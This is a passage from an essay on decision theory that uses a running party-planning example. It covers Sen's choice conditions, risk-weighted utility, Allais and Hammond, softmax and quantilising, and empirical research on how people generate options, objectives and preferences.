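In the third row, Kim thinks rain and sun are equally likely but cares more about parties on sunny days, so her utilities are 1.4 times as large in sun and 0.6 times as large in rain. In the last row, her degrees of belief are the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, and Buchak's rule squares them, which gives 0.7 and 0.3.

It is unclear how many different states of mind the table describes. If credences only summarise preferences, all four rows describe the same one. The draft defends a view on which Zynda's rule and expected utility are two notations for one state of mind, while the other two rows describe people who think differently. Zynda treats as real only what all the representations have in common. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves too little, because we could then say that Kim thinks sun is more likely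 than rain but not that she thinks it is *much* more likely.

### Scoring whatever the rule recommends

The theorems don't apply to people whose preferences violate the axioms, but a simpler method works for any rule for choosing. In each decision problem, we give a score of 1 to whatever the rule recommends and 0 to everything else. The rule then always recommends the option with the highest score.

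If Kim's rule is to hold the party in the venue with the *lowest* expected utility, we can score the living room 1 and the garden and the porch 0, and she maximises the score by choosing the living room. Someone who takes *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A* also maximises if we assign new scores for each pair. But we have to apply the rule before we can find the scores, so they can't help anyone follow it. No choice could count as evidence that someone was failing to maximise, so we learn nothing about people from the claim that they all maximise in this sense.

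The same problem can arise when a philosopher interprets people by assuming that they maximise. David Lewis considered it nearly true by definition that rational agents maximise expected value given their beliefs and desires. Buchak warns that if we adjust our interpretation of someone until nothing they do could count as failing to maximise, the interpretation becomes uninformative.

Updateless decision theory has attracted a similar complaint because of *M*, the function that supplies the probabilities of what would follow from each output. Suppose *M* assigns probability 1 to an agent getting $10 if it takes the $5 bill and nothing if it takes the $10 bill. The agent then maximises expected utility according to *M* by taking the $5 bill. Any other choice can be made to maximise expected utility in the same way, with a different *M*.

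Participants in a LessWrong discussion argued about this using the game in which two copies of Kim must give different letters. One wrote down an *M* that led UDT1, the original version of the theory, to win. Another objected that the first had picked this *M* because it gave the right answer, and could just as well have "proved" that an agent makes the worst possible choice.

The first participant responded with three conditions on *M*. For each output, *M* must assign probability 1 to a single outcome. Its forecast for the output the agent actually gives must be accurate. Its forecast for the other output must match what would happen if someone changed the agent's output and left the other copy's alone. In this game, every *M* that meets these conditions leads the copies to give different letters. The critic still didn't see why *M* should assign probability 1, since nothing in the problem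 determines what the other copy will do. But the conditions are the right kind of answer to the complaint, because they restrict *M* without relying on which letters win.

### Consistency across menus

"Kim maximises" is informative about Kim only if we fix the scores independently of the verdict. For instance, we could find her utilities by asking her about simple lotteries, then predict which venue she will choose, and her choice could prove us wrong. The scores should also not depend on which other options are available.

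Even if we don't know the scores, we can test whether someone's choices fit a score that is independent of the menu. Sen stated two conditions for this, known as alpha and beta:

- **Alpha:** if an agent would choose an option from a large menu, she would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- **Beta:** if an agent would be willing to choose either of two options from a small menu, then on any larger menu she would be willing to choose both of them or neither.

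Choices that maximise something meet two conditions. First, an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it, just as the tallest person in France is also the tallest person in her town. Second, if two options are both chosen from the smaller menu and one of them is chosen from the larger, so is the other. If two people tie for tallest in the town and one is the tallest in France, the other is too. Conversely, suppose an agent chooses at least one option from every menu drawn from a finite collection, and her choices meet both conditions. Then a single complete and transitive ranking accounts for all her choices, and we can number the options to match.

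An agent with gaps in her preferences can violate beta. Suppose Kim may choose either law or music. If law with a $100 scholarship is added as a third option, she may still choose music but may no longer choose law without the scholarship.

The rule of minimax regret fails alpha. An agent's regret in a state is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in that state from the options on the menu. The rule tells her to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Suppose there are two states, and option *a* pays 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while option *b* pays 4 in both. If the first state occurs, choosing *b* costs her 6 compared with *a*. If the second occurs, choosing *a* costs her 4 compared with *b*. She should therefore choose *a*. Now add option *c*, which pays 0 in the first state and 9 in the second:

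| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Greatest regret without *c* | Greatest regret with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| *b* | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| *c* | 0 | 9 | – | 10 |

She should now choose *b*. She doesn't want *c*, but its payoff of 9 has raised the standard that *a* has to meet in the second state. She chooses *b* from the menu of three but not from the menu of two, which violates alpha.

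No expected utility maximiser with these payoffs as utilities would choose *b* from all three options, because *b* beats *a* only if the probability of the first state is below 0.4 and beats *c* only if that probability is above 5/9.

An agent who follows minimax regret fits the procedure claim, because she calculates a number for each option and takes the option with the best one. But an option's number can change from one menu to the next. Kim's aunt is the opposite case, because she never calculates anything but her habitual choices satisfy alpha and beta.

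One could defend alpha by saying that *b* is a different option once *c* is available. This is sometimes reasonable. A guest may take a slice of cake when two are left but refuse when only one is left. Her choices violate alpha if we describe her options as cake and no cake, but she may care about not taking the last slice, and taking cake means taking the last slice only on the smaller menu. However, if we always include the menu in the description of an option, no option appears on two menus, and alpha and beta rule out nothing.

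### Maximising something other than expected utility

A rule can pass Sen's tests and still not maximise expected utility. Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which favoured the porch over the garden at a 0.3 chance of rain, is an example. If an option's outcomes run from the worst, *x*<sub>1</sub>, to the best, *x*<sub>n</sub>, its risk-weighted value is

U(x<sub>1</sub>) + Σ r(P(x<sub>i</sub> or better)) × (U(x<sub>i</sub>) − U(x<sub>i−1</sub>))

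The sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best. The function *r* adjusts the probabilities, and for Kim's party it squared them. If *r* leaves the probabilities unchanged, the formula gives expected utility. An option's value doesn't depend on the other options, so a complete ranking exists and the agent satisfies both alpha and beta.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble that offers a small chance of $5 million and an even smaller chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth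 1 and $5 million be worth 2, and let *r* be the square:

| Pair | Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0.89 chance of $1 million, 0.10 chance of $5 million, 0.01 chance of nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Second | 0.11 chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Second | 0.10 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

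The risk-weighted agent makes the popular choice in both pairs, which violates independence. No expected utility maximiser can make both choices, whatever her utilities for money. If getting nothing has zero utility, she prefers the certain million only if she values $5 million at less than 1.1 times the value of $1 million, and she prefers the 10 per cent chance of $5 million only if she values it at more than that.

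The theorems therefore don't show that a consistent chooser must maximise expected utility in particular. Buchak explains that weaker axioms can still yield a probability function and a utility function, but the agent then maximises a combination of the two other than expected utility. Anyone defending expected utility has to defend the stronger axioms.

### What Hammond's theorem rules out

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond derived the main axioms of expected utility by looking at choices made over time. He started from the idea that an agent should value acts only for their consequences, and based the derivation on principles that he thought expressed this idea.

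We can see how independence follows by turning Allais's two pairs into sequences. Suppose there is a 0.11 chance that Kim will get to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. If she doesn't get to choose, she receives $1 million in the first version and nothing in the second. Her two plans in the first version have exactly the consequences of Allais's first pair, and her two plans in the second have those of his second pair.

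If Kim does get to choose, she faces the same two options in both versions. On Hammond's principles, her choice should depend only on the consequences still open to her, so she should choose the same option in both. She should also judge a plan only by its consequences, so her preferences between plans should match what she would go on to do. She must therefore prefer either the certain million in both of Allais's pairs or the gamble in both, which rules out the popular choices.

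With the utilities in the table, a risk-weighted Kim would start the first version by planning to take the certain million, because that plan is worth 1 and planning to gamble is worth 0.9901. But if she reaches the choice, the certain million is still worth 1, while the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. If she evaluates her options afresh at that point, she abandons her plan and gambles.

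She can avoid this by being resolute and taking the million as planned. Her choice then depends on what she would have received if she had not been given a choice, which Hammond's principles forbid. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will gamble, so she would pay a little to make a binding decision now, before she learns whether the choice will arise, even though that information is free. Buchak mentions a related argument by Peter Wakker (1988) that violating one of the axioms leads an agent to avoid some free information.

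Hammond's theorem therefore shows that maximising risk-weighted utility is incompatible with his principles about choice over time. A defender of Buchak's rule can reject one of these principles. For instance, she may think that the certain million is valuable in the first version partly because it completes a plan with no risk, and that this is still a good reason to take it later.

### Rules that choose at random

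Some rules seem not to maximise because they deliberately give worse options a chance. Softmax, which the reinforcement learners in Death in Damascus used, is one of them. It starts from a default distribution *d*, which gives each option a probability before the agent considers its value. It then chooses each option with a probability proportional to

d(option) × e<sup>EU(option)/T</sup>

*T* is called the temperature. A high temperature keeps the agent close to the default, and a low one makes her take the best option nearly every time.

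If Kim's default gives each venue a probability of one third and *T* is 10, she chooses the garden about 50 per cent of the time, the porch 41 per cent and the living room 9 per cent. These probabilities maximise a quantity, but she has to choose a whole distribution π instead of a venue:

Σ π(option) × EU(option) − T × Σ π(option) × ln(π(option) / d(option))

The first part is her expected utility from choosing at random according to π. The second is a penalty for departing from the default, which is zero if π and *d* are the same and grows as they diverge.

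| Way of choosing | Expected utility | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the garden | 70.00 | 10.99 | 59.01 |
| Each venue a third of the time | 63.67 | 0.00 | 63.67 |
| Softmax | 67.63 | 1.68 | 65.95 |

Softmax makes this difference larger than any other distribution does. An ordinary expected utility maximiser never gains by mixing the garden with a worse venue, so this description needs the penalty. Kim's choice can also be described as maximising over venues. If she added a particular kind of random noise to each venue's score and took the highest total, she would choose each venue with the same probabilities as softmax.

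Quantilising uses a cap instead of a penalty. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 for AI systems, as an alternative to maximising when the stated utilities might be wrong. A quantiliser ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the default distribution and chooses at random from that part. Suppose *q* is 1/2 and Kim's default again gives each venue a probability of 1/3. The top half contains all of the garden's 1/3 and half of the porch's 1/3. She therefore chooses the garden with probability 2/3, the porch with probability 1/3, and never the living room.

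This is the distribution with the highest expected utility among those that give no option more than 1/*q* times its default probability. Here the cap is 2/3 for each venue. Kim would like to choose the garden every time, so she gives it as much probability as the cap allows and the rest to the porch. The cap also limits the damage if her utilities leave out something important. With *q* at one half, quantilising can cause at most twice as much unforeseen harm on average as the default would, whatever the harm turns out to be.

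Taylor's alternative to maximising is therefore also a form of maximising, under a constraint. But this description, like the one for softmax, is informative only if we fix the default distribution in advance. If we could pick the default afterwards, we could describe Kim as following softmax whatever nonzero probabilities she gave the three venues. We would only have to give a high default probability to any venue she chose more often than its utility would suggest.

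With a fixed default and temperature, the two rules make different predictions. Suppose the living room is unavailable and the default is one half for each of the other venues. If Kim uses softmax at the same temperature, she still favours the garden over the porch by about 1.22 to 1. If she quantilises with *q* at one half, the cap on each venue rises to 1, and she always chooses the garden.

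## Where do the options and the possible outcomes come from?

Whether Kim maximises expected utility or quantilises, she starts with three places and two kinds of weather. Neither rule determines which places and kinds of weather she considers, and her answer can change if she considers others.

### The steps before the arithmetic

Before Kim can do any arithmetic, she has to list her options and the possible outcomes, decide how much she values each outcome, and estimate the chance of rain. *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* (2023) calls these steps "magic".

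"Rain" could mean a single drop, a drizzle or a downpour, for five minutes or all afternoon. The options can be divided in the same way, since a garden party with a piñata differs from one without. If ten yes-or-no questions distinguish the possible parties and another ten distinguish the possible kinds of weather, there are more than a million outcomes to value (1,024 × 1,024), compared with six in Kim's table.

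The number of probabilities to judge grows too. A reader of the essay points out that the probabilities of two claims do not determine the probability that both are true. If one claim has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. So even if Kim knows the chance of rain and the chance of wind, she still has to judge the chance of both. With ten yes-or-no questions about the weather, she would need 1,023 separate probabilities.

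The essay also mentions a plan that Kim's table leaves out, which is to hold the party outdoors but keep the cake inside. Suppose this plan is worth 95 in the sun, where it is slightly inconvenient, and 20 in the rain, where it saves the cake.

| Option | Expected utility, 0.3 chance of rain | Expected utility, 0.4 chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 70 | 60 |
| Outdoors, cake inside | 72.5 | 65 |
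| Porch | 68 | 64 |
| Indoors | 53 | 54 |

The new plan beats the other three in both columns. It is the best option whenever the chance of rain is between 0.2 and about 0.43, which includes the point where the garden and the porch tie. Kim calculated correctly with her original table, and checking her sums would not have led her to this plan.

However, the final arithmetic is easy in the party example only because the earlier steps left a short table. With three places and ten possible observations, Kim had 59,049 policies, and scoring them all would take real work.

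The essay claims that GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023, could do all the "magic" in the party problem about as well as a person. But in an attempt by GPT-4 that a reader posted, the decision tree puts the weather before the choice of venue, as if Kim could wait and see whether it rained, and adds each option's cost to the enjoyment instead of subtracting it. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what current ones can do. *DeLLMa* (Ollie Liu and colleagues, 2025) had language models list the relevant unknowns, estimate their probabilities and compare outcomes, and then calculated expected utilities from the answers. This improved accuracy by up to 40 per cent over other ways of prompting the models. But the problems, such as which crop to plant, came with a list of options, so the models did not have to think of any.

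### What counts as an option?

We could describe Kim's options as parties, as attempts to hold parties, or as decisions to hold them. The description makes no difference to her choice of venue, but sometimes it matters. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that we can calculate an expected utility for any statement, including "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago". That statement would have a very high expected utility, but nobody can now make it true. An instruction to maximise expected utility therefore needs a rule for which statements count as options.

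If we count every act that the agent is able to perform as an option, we can overvalue acts that the agent might try and fail to perform. *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) gives an example. You may pull one of two levers, and each pays $100 if you pull it. The first always works, but you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the second will jam. "Pull the second lever" has the same expected value as "pull the first lever", $100, because the calculation assumes that you succeed in pulling it and leaves out the possibility that it jams. If we instead describe the option as *trying* to pull the second lever, its expected value is only $50.

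The description of an act can also contain facts that the agent doesn't know. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone deciding whether to eat a berry that is a blueberry but, for all she knows, might be a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose she gives poison a 10 per cent chance, and values eating a blueberry at 1 and being poisoned at −100. "Eat a blueberry" scores 1, because the description rules out poison. "Eat this berry" scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Both describe the same act, but she should use the second description and leave the berry alone.

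Hedden proposes three conditions on an agent's options. She must be able to take each of them, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He supports the last condition with the case of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek, and her mental twin, who comes to another. Jane can cross her creek and her twin cannot cross hers, but their beliefs and desires are the same. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to expect one of them to wade in and the other to go straight home.

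Hedden's solution is that options are always decisions. Jane and her twin can both decide to ford the creek, even though only one would succeed, and the value of deciding takes into account the chance of failure. But this meets all three conditions only if the decisions a person can make depend on her beliefs and desires alone. He thinks any attractive account of decisions will imply this. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, for example, you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would be ineffective.

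Whether we treat options as acts or as decisions can affect what someone should do. Mullen discusses a standard case in which Professor Procrastinate is invited to write a chapter for an anthology. Suppose that accepting and writing it is worth 10, accepting and never writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If "accept and write" is one of his options, it is the best one. But if his options are decisions he can make now, he has to account for what he will do later. If he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will never write the chapter, deciding to accept is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so he should decline.

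Hedden uses the same idea against money-pump arguments. When a trader offers Kim the first swap between law and music, she can decide about that swap, but she cannot make the whole series of swaps at that moment. On Hedden's view, we can therefore assess each decision for rationality but not the series.

### Agents who cannot make a decision

Hedden's account has a problem if something outside the agent's mind can stop her from making a decision. Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020) describes a man who can decide to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would alter his brain if he were about to decide to jump. He doesn't want to jump, so the angel never intervenes, and he buys the tickets. The angel has removed one option without changing anything in his mind, so two people with the same beliefs and desires could have different options.

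Hedden originally answered that rational requirements don't apply to people under this kind of surveillance. Koon objects that the man still ought to have invested his money. Hedden later restricted the exemption to people prevented from choosing the option that looks best to them. Koon answers with a case in which an imp blocks only the decision to invest, and the man should still prefer the lottery tickets to the woodchipper.

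Koon also gives a more general argument. However safe you are, someone in exactly your state of mind could be about to be struck by lightning and unable to do anything. If options require ability, that person has no options, and if people in the same state of mind always have the same options, neither do you. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world, and suggests that they are complete combinations of simple bodily movements.

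Mullen gives up a different condition. He thinks that in a typical case your options are the decisions you are certain you can make, whether or not you can actually make them. To avoid requiring the impossible, he says that you ought to do as much of the best option as you can, and that if you can't even decide on it, there is nothing you ought to do.

Schwarz thinks our usual descriptions of decisions are too coarse. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle by controlling the exact forces in his joints. He is in effect choosing between thousands of bodily configurations, but he couldn't describe any of them. The description "decide to shoot at the target" covers them all, including the ones that would miss.

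Schwarz therefore takes options to be primitive labels. Each label stands for an internal state that controls behaviour, like a motor command in a robot, but it doesn't describe that state or anything else. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow when she selects it. A robot might give an 80 per cent probability to moving left if it selects label *X*, and a 20 per cent probability to staying where it is. If moving left is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, *X* is worth 8. If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, it might lower the probability of moving to 50 per cent, and *X* would then be worth 5. The label stays the same, so the robot doesn't need a new list of options when its beliefs about the floor change.

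The three accounts give different results in Mullen's version of the creek. Brenda thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a demon will strike her down just before she can decide to ford it. Suppose that getting across is worth 10, going home 0 and being struck down −100, and that there is in fact no demon. For simplicity, assume that if she decides to cross, she will succeed.

| Account | How it treats fording the creek | Recommendation |
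|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Brenda can in fact decide to ford it, so this decision is an option, and it is worth 10 | Decide to ford the creek |
| Mullen | She is not certain that she can decide to ford it, so a conditional replaces the decision, and it is worth −45 | Go home |
| Schwarz | She may lack control over her own decisions, so the theory may not apply | None |

On Hedden's definition, the decision scores 10 because Brenda can make it only if the demon doesn't strike. This is the same mistake as with the lever, except that she doubts whether she can decide rather than whether she can act. Mullen replaces the decision with the conditional "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would". The demon might still strike if this conditional is true, so with the probability of a strike still at one half, the option is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Schwarz would restrict decision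 theory to agents with full control over their decisions, but admits that this might also exclude agents who merely suspect they lack it.

Mullen's answer seems the most sensible for Brenda, though it is odd to say she chooses a conditional. The problem also arises without demons. Mullen notes that addiction or a phobia can prevent someone from making a decision, and a smoker may well doubt whether she can decide to stop.

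Schwarz thinks we can keep listing ordinary acts in our tables for everyday purposes. Kim could always do countless other things, such as try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but leaving these out rarely affects the verdict. However, she cannot use a theory of options to work out which omissions are harmless. She loses nothing by leaving out the Riemann hypothesis, but she loses 2.5 by leaving out the plan with the cake.

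### Small worlds

Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in 1954, when he set out his theory of choice. Taken to its limit, the proverb "look before you leap" would require someone to consider every policy for the rest of her life and choose one now. Savage thought this was absurdly beyond human powers, and that people could not plan even a picnic this way. He looked for a compromise with another proverb people follow, "cross that bridge when you come to it". He proposed that an agent apply his theory to a small world, a simplified problem that ignores most of the differences between possible situations.

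Each outcome in a small world is in effect a further gamble, so its utility should equal the expected utility of that gamble. In Savage's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or no car. Owning a convertible is an outcome in the small world, but its value depends on future weather, repairs and much else.

Kim's value for a garden party in the rain should therefore be an average over all kinds of rain. Suppose she set it at 0 because she imagined a downpour. On reflection, she thinks that if it rains, there is a two-thirds chance of drizzle, in which the garden would be worth 30. The correct value is then 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 0 = 20. If the porch is worth 40 in either kind of rain, its score is still 64. With a 0.4 chance of rain, the garden now scores higher, at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

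Kim could have got this right by keeping her two kinds of weather and writing 20 instead of 0, but she had to think about drizzle to find the 20. A small world is adequate if a more detailed one would lead to the same choice, and she can only check this by working out some of the detail she wanted to avoid.

Savage gave no rule for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, and that no complete set of principles for it was possible.

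### Possibilities that the agent had not thought of

Kim could have distinguished drizzle from a downpour at any time, but it is harder to say what she should do when she discovers a possibility that had never occurred to her. Learning from evidence usually means revising existing credences, and she has no credence in this possibility to revise.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed that when someone becomes aware of new possibilities, the probabilities of the old ones should keep the same ratios. Suppose Kim gives sun a probability of 0.7 and rain 0.3, then realises it might hail. If she gives hail a probability of 0.1, she should lower sun to 0.63 and rain to 0.27, which keeps their ratio at seven to three.

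The rule doesn't determine the 0.1, and Kim's choice may depend on it. If hail makes the garden worth −50 and the porch worth 30, and *h* is the probability of hail, then:

EU(garden) = 70(1 − h) − 50h = 70 − 120h

EU(porch) = 68(1 − h) + 30h = 68 − 38h

The porch is better if the probability of hail is above about 2.4 per cent. Someone who gives hail a 1 per cent chance and someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance should choose different places, though both follow the rule.

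Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the old ratios should sometimes change. For example, thinking of hail might make Kim realise that the air will be more unstable than she had assumed, which would make rain more likely relative to sun. So she would have to judge whether the new possibility is relevant to her old beliefs before applying Karni and Vierø's rule.

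These theories start once the agent has become aware of something. They do not explain why hail occurred to her, or how she might have thought of it sooner. They also do not explain how she thinks of new options. Once Kim has thought of keeping the cake inside, she can value its outcomes and add a row to the table, but nothing in the original three rows would lead her to that option.

### How often do people compare options?

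Experienced people often act without listing their options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco (1986) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At more than 80 per cent of these points, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works in it. They found evidence that a commander had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12 per cent of the points.

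The commanders said they were not considering alternatives or assessing probabilities. But they were describing incidents from memory, and they may have rejected some options too quickly to remember. They were also experts under extreme time pressure, so we can't infer from the figures how often people compare options when choosing a house or a career.

In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab studied how people come up with options. They showed 85 handball players video scenes of an attack and froze each one when the attacker with the ball had to act. The players named the first action that came to mind, then any others, and finally the one they considered best. They usually produced only two or three options, and the earlier ones tended to be better. A player who stopped after the first would therefore often do well, and one who kept thinking could replace a good option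 with a worse one. Because the instructions asked for several options, the experiment can't show how often players compare options during a match.

In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021), Adam Morris and colleagues separated how people think of options from how they evaluate them, in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. Options that had been valuable in the past came to mind more readily, even when their past value was irrelevant to the present problem. People then evaluated the few options that had come to mind according to what the problem required.

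This is some evidence that people compare options, but only after memory has selected them by a different standard. If porch parties have always gone well for Kim, the porch will come to mind even when the garden would be better. If she has never separated the cake from the party, that plan may not occur to her.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that our existing plans also filter the options we consider, because we normally don't deliberate about options that conflict with them. If Kim has arranged for someone to paint the porch tomorrow, she won't consider holding the party there, although she could cancel the painter. If the chance of rain is 0.4, she would then miss the best of her original three options.

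Bratman thinks this filtering is mostly useful. People have limited time to deliberate, and they could not coordinate their own activities or rely on one another if they reopened every plan whenever a new choice came up. But the filter isn't absolute, and Kim can reconsider the painting if enough depends on the party. She has to notice that reconsidering might be worthwhile without first working out what the porch would be worth.

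### Searching for options

One could reply that looking for options is itself an optimisation problem. Thinking for another minute is one of Kim's options, so she can compare the expected gain with the value of her time. Suppose she believes that another minute's thought has a 20 per cent chance of producing a plan that is better by 2.5. The expected gain is 0.5, so she should keep thinking if a minute of her time is worth less than that.

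Computers search for options in a similar way. A chess program can generate the moves in a position from the rules and then look for a good one. Kim could also generate her options systematically. Three places for the party, two places for the cake, and a piñata or no piñata give twelve combinations. One of them would be a garden party with the cake kept inside, even if she had never thought of it as a separate plan.

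This works if someone has already specified what the search can vary. The rules of chess do this for the program, but Kim has to work out for herself that the location of the cake matters and the colour of the napkins doesn't. Her estimate of a 20 per cent chance also concerns plans she can't yet describe, so she has to base it on something like how often a minute's thought has helped her in the past. She also has to choose how to search. She could think for another minute, ask a friend or look at photographs of last year's party. If she has to search for these options as well, she needs another way of deciding how long to spend on that search.

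At some point, ideas have to come to Kim without a calculation. An outside observer could still describe her memory as a good solution to a search problem, since what worked before is often worth considering first. If experience has trained her memory well, the first few ideas that come to mind may be as good as any she could have found in the time. She can benefit from this without knowing it, just as the fire commanders did not need to compare different ways of fighting a fire.

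## Where do the values to be maximised come from?

Kim also needed a utility for each outcome of her party. An agent who maximises expected utility takes these numbers as given. But if Kim has to work out what she wants from the party as well as how to get it, finding the numbers is part of her deciding.

### Objectives that people forget

Suppose Kim thinks about the food, the view and the rain when she sets her values, but forgets that her neighbours have a new baby. If she had remembered, she would have taken 10 off both garden outcomes because of the noise. At a 0.3 chance of rain, the garden's score would then fall from 70 to 60, below the porch's 68.

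Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out in this way. They asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice the students had already made. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched the ticked items to their own lists. A ticked item with no match was an objective they had missed. A third study used the same method with students who were still choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about their objectives.

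| Decision | People with usable answers | Relevant objectives, on average | Already on their own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students considered many of the missed objectives important. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35 per cent had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave the objectives they had listed an average of 7.4 and the ones they had missed 6.8.

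Keeney found much the same outside the classroom when he interviewed 12 executives about the aims of a new software company. They later agreed on a combined list of 39 objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned 14.

Bond and colleagues did not test whether people who miss objectives make worse decisions. The master list may also have given students some new objectives, as well as reminding them of ones they already had. A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may start to care about it only then. The high ratings make it unlikely that students ticked extra items just to look thorough, but they don't rule this out.

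In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives, of similar quality, if they saw category names, or if they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. The warning didn't suggest any particular objective, so the people who received it probably already cared about at least some of the ones they added.

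### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Even when people know what matters to them, their values can depend on how someone asks about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. The two bets in each pair had similar average winnings, as in this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
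- **Long shot:** a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but priced the long shot higher 88 per cent of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

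No expected utility maximiser would do this. Her lowest selling price for a bet is the sum of money that has the same utility for her as the bet. If she puts a higher price on the long shot, it has the higher expected utility, so she should choose it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript they circulated, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot, and he said he was satisfied with his answers. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from him for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet. When told that their answers were inconsistent, six of the 11 students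 soon changed some of their answers. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained a series of trades like this one, and two refused.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott recognised that the result seemed to imply that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that they tried to discredit the result with experiments that dealt with 13 possible objections, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

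Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the probabilities. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when they need them, by a method that depends on the question, instead of looking up a ranking they already have.

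This raises a doubt about Kim's utilities. She valued a sunny porch at 80 by finding a lottery she considered equally good, but people who match options in this way may not make choices that agree with the values they gave. In one study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

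Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, concludes that if preferences are neither stable nor coherent, no utility function exists. The experiments don't show that all preferences are like this. Preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like restaurant meals instead of money, and economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. They take this as evidence that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, but it also suggests that people construct them from something fairly stable.

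The representation theorems still hold, but they don't apply to the many students who violated the axioms. We could describe a student's choices with one utility function and his prices with another, but we couldn't tell from either which bet he values more.

### Deliberating about ends

The philosophers Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram think that working out what one values is a normal part of reasoning well. Applied to Kim, their argument goes roughly as follows:

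1. To score the outcomes, Kim needs ends that are definite enough for her to judge how well each outcome achieves them.
2. Many of the ends people start with are too vague for this. Kim wants a good party, but she hasn't settled whether that means dancing or long conversations.
3. Making an end more definite is different from finding a means to it. Either kind of evening would be a good party, so wanting a good party doesn't favour one over the other.
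4. People can have better or worse reasons for making an end definite in a particular way.
5. So rational deliberation includes settling ends, and Kim must do some of it before she can maximise.

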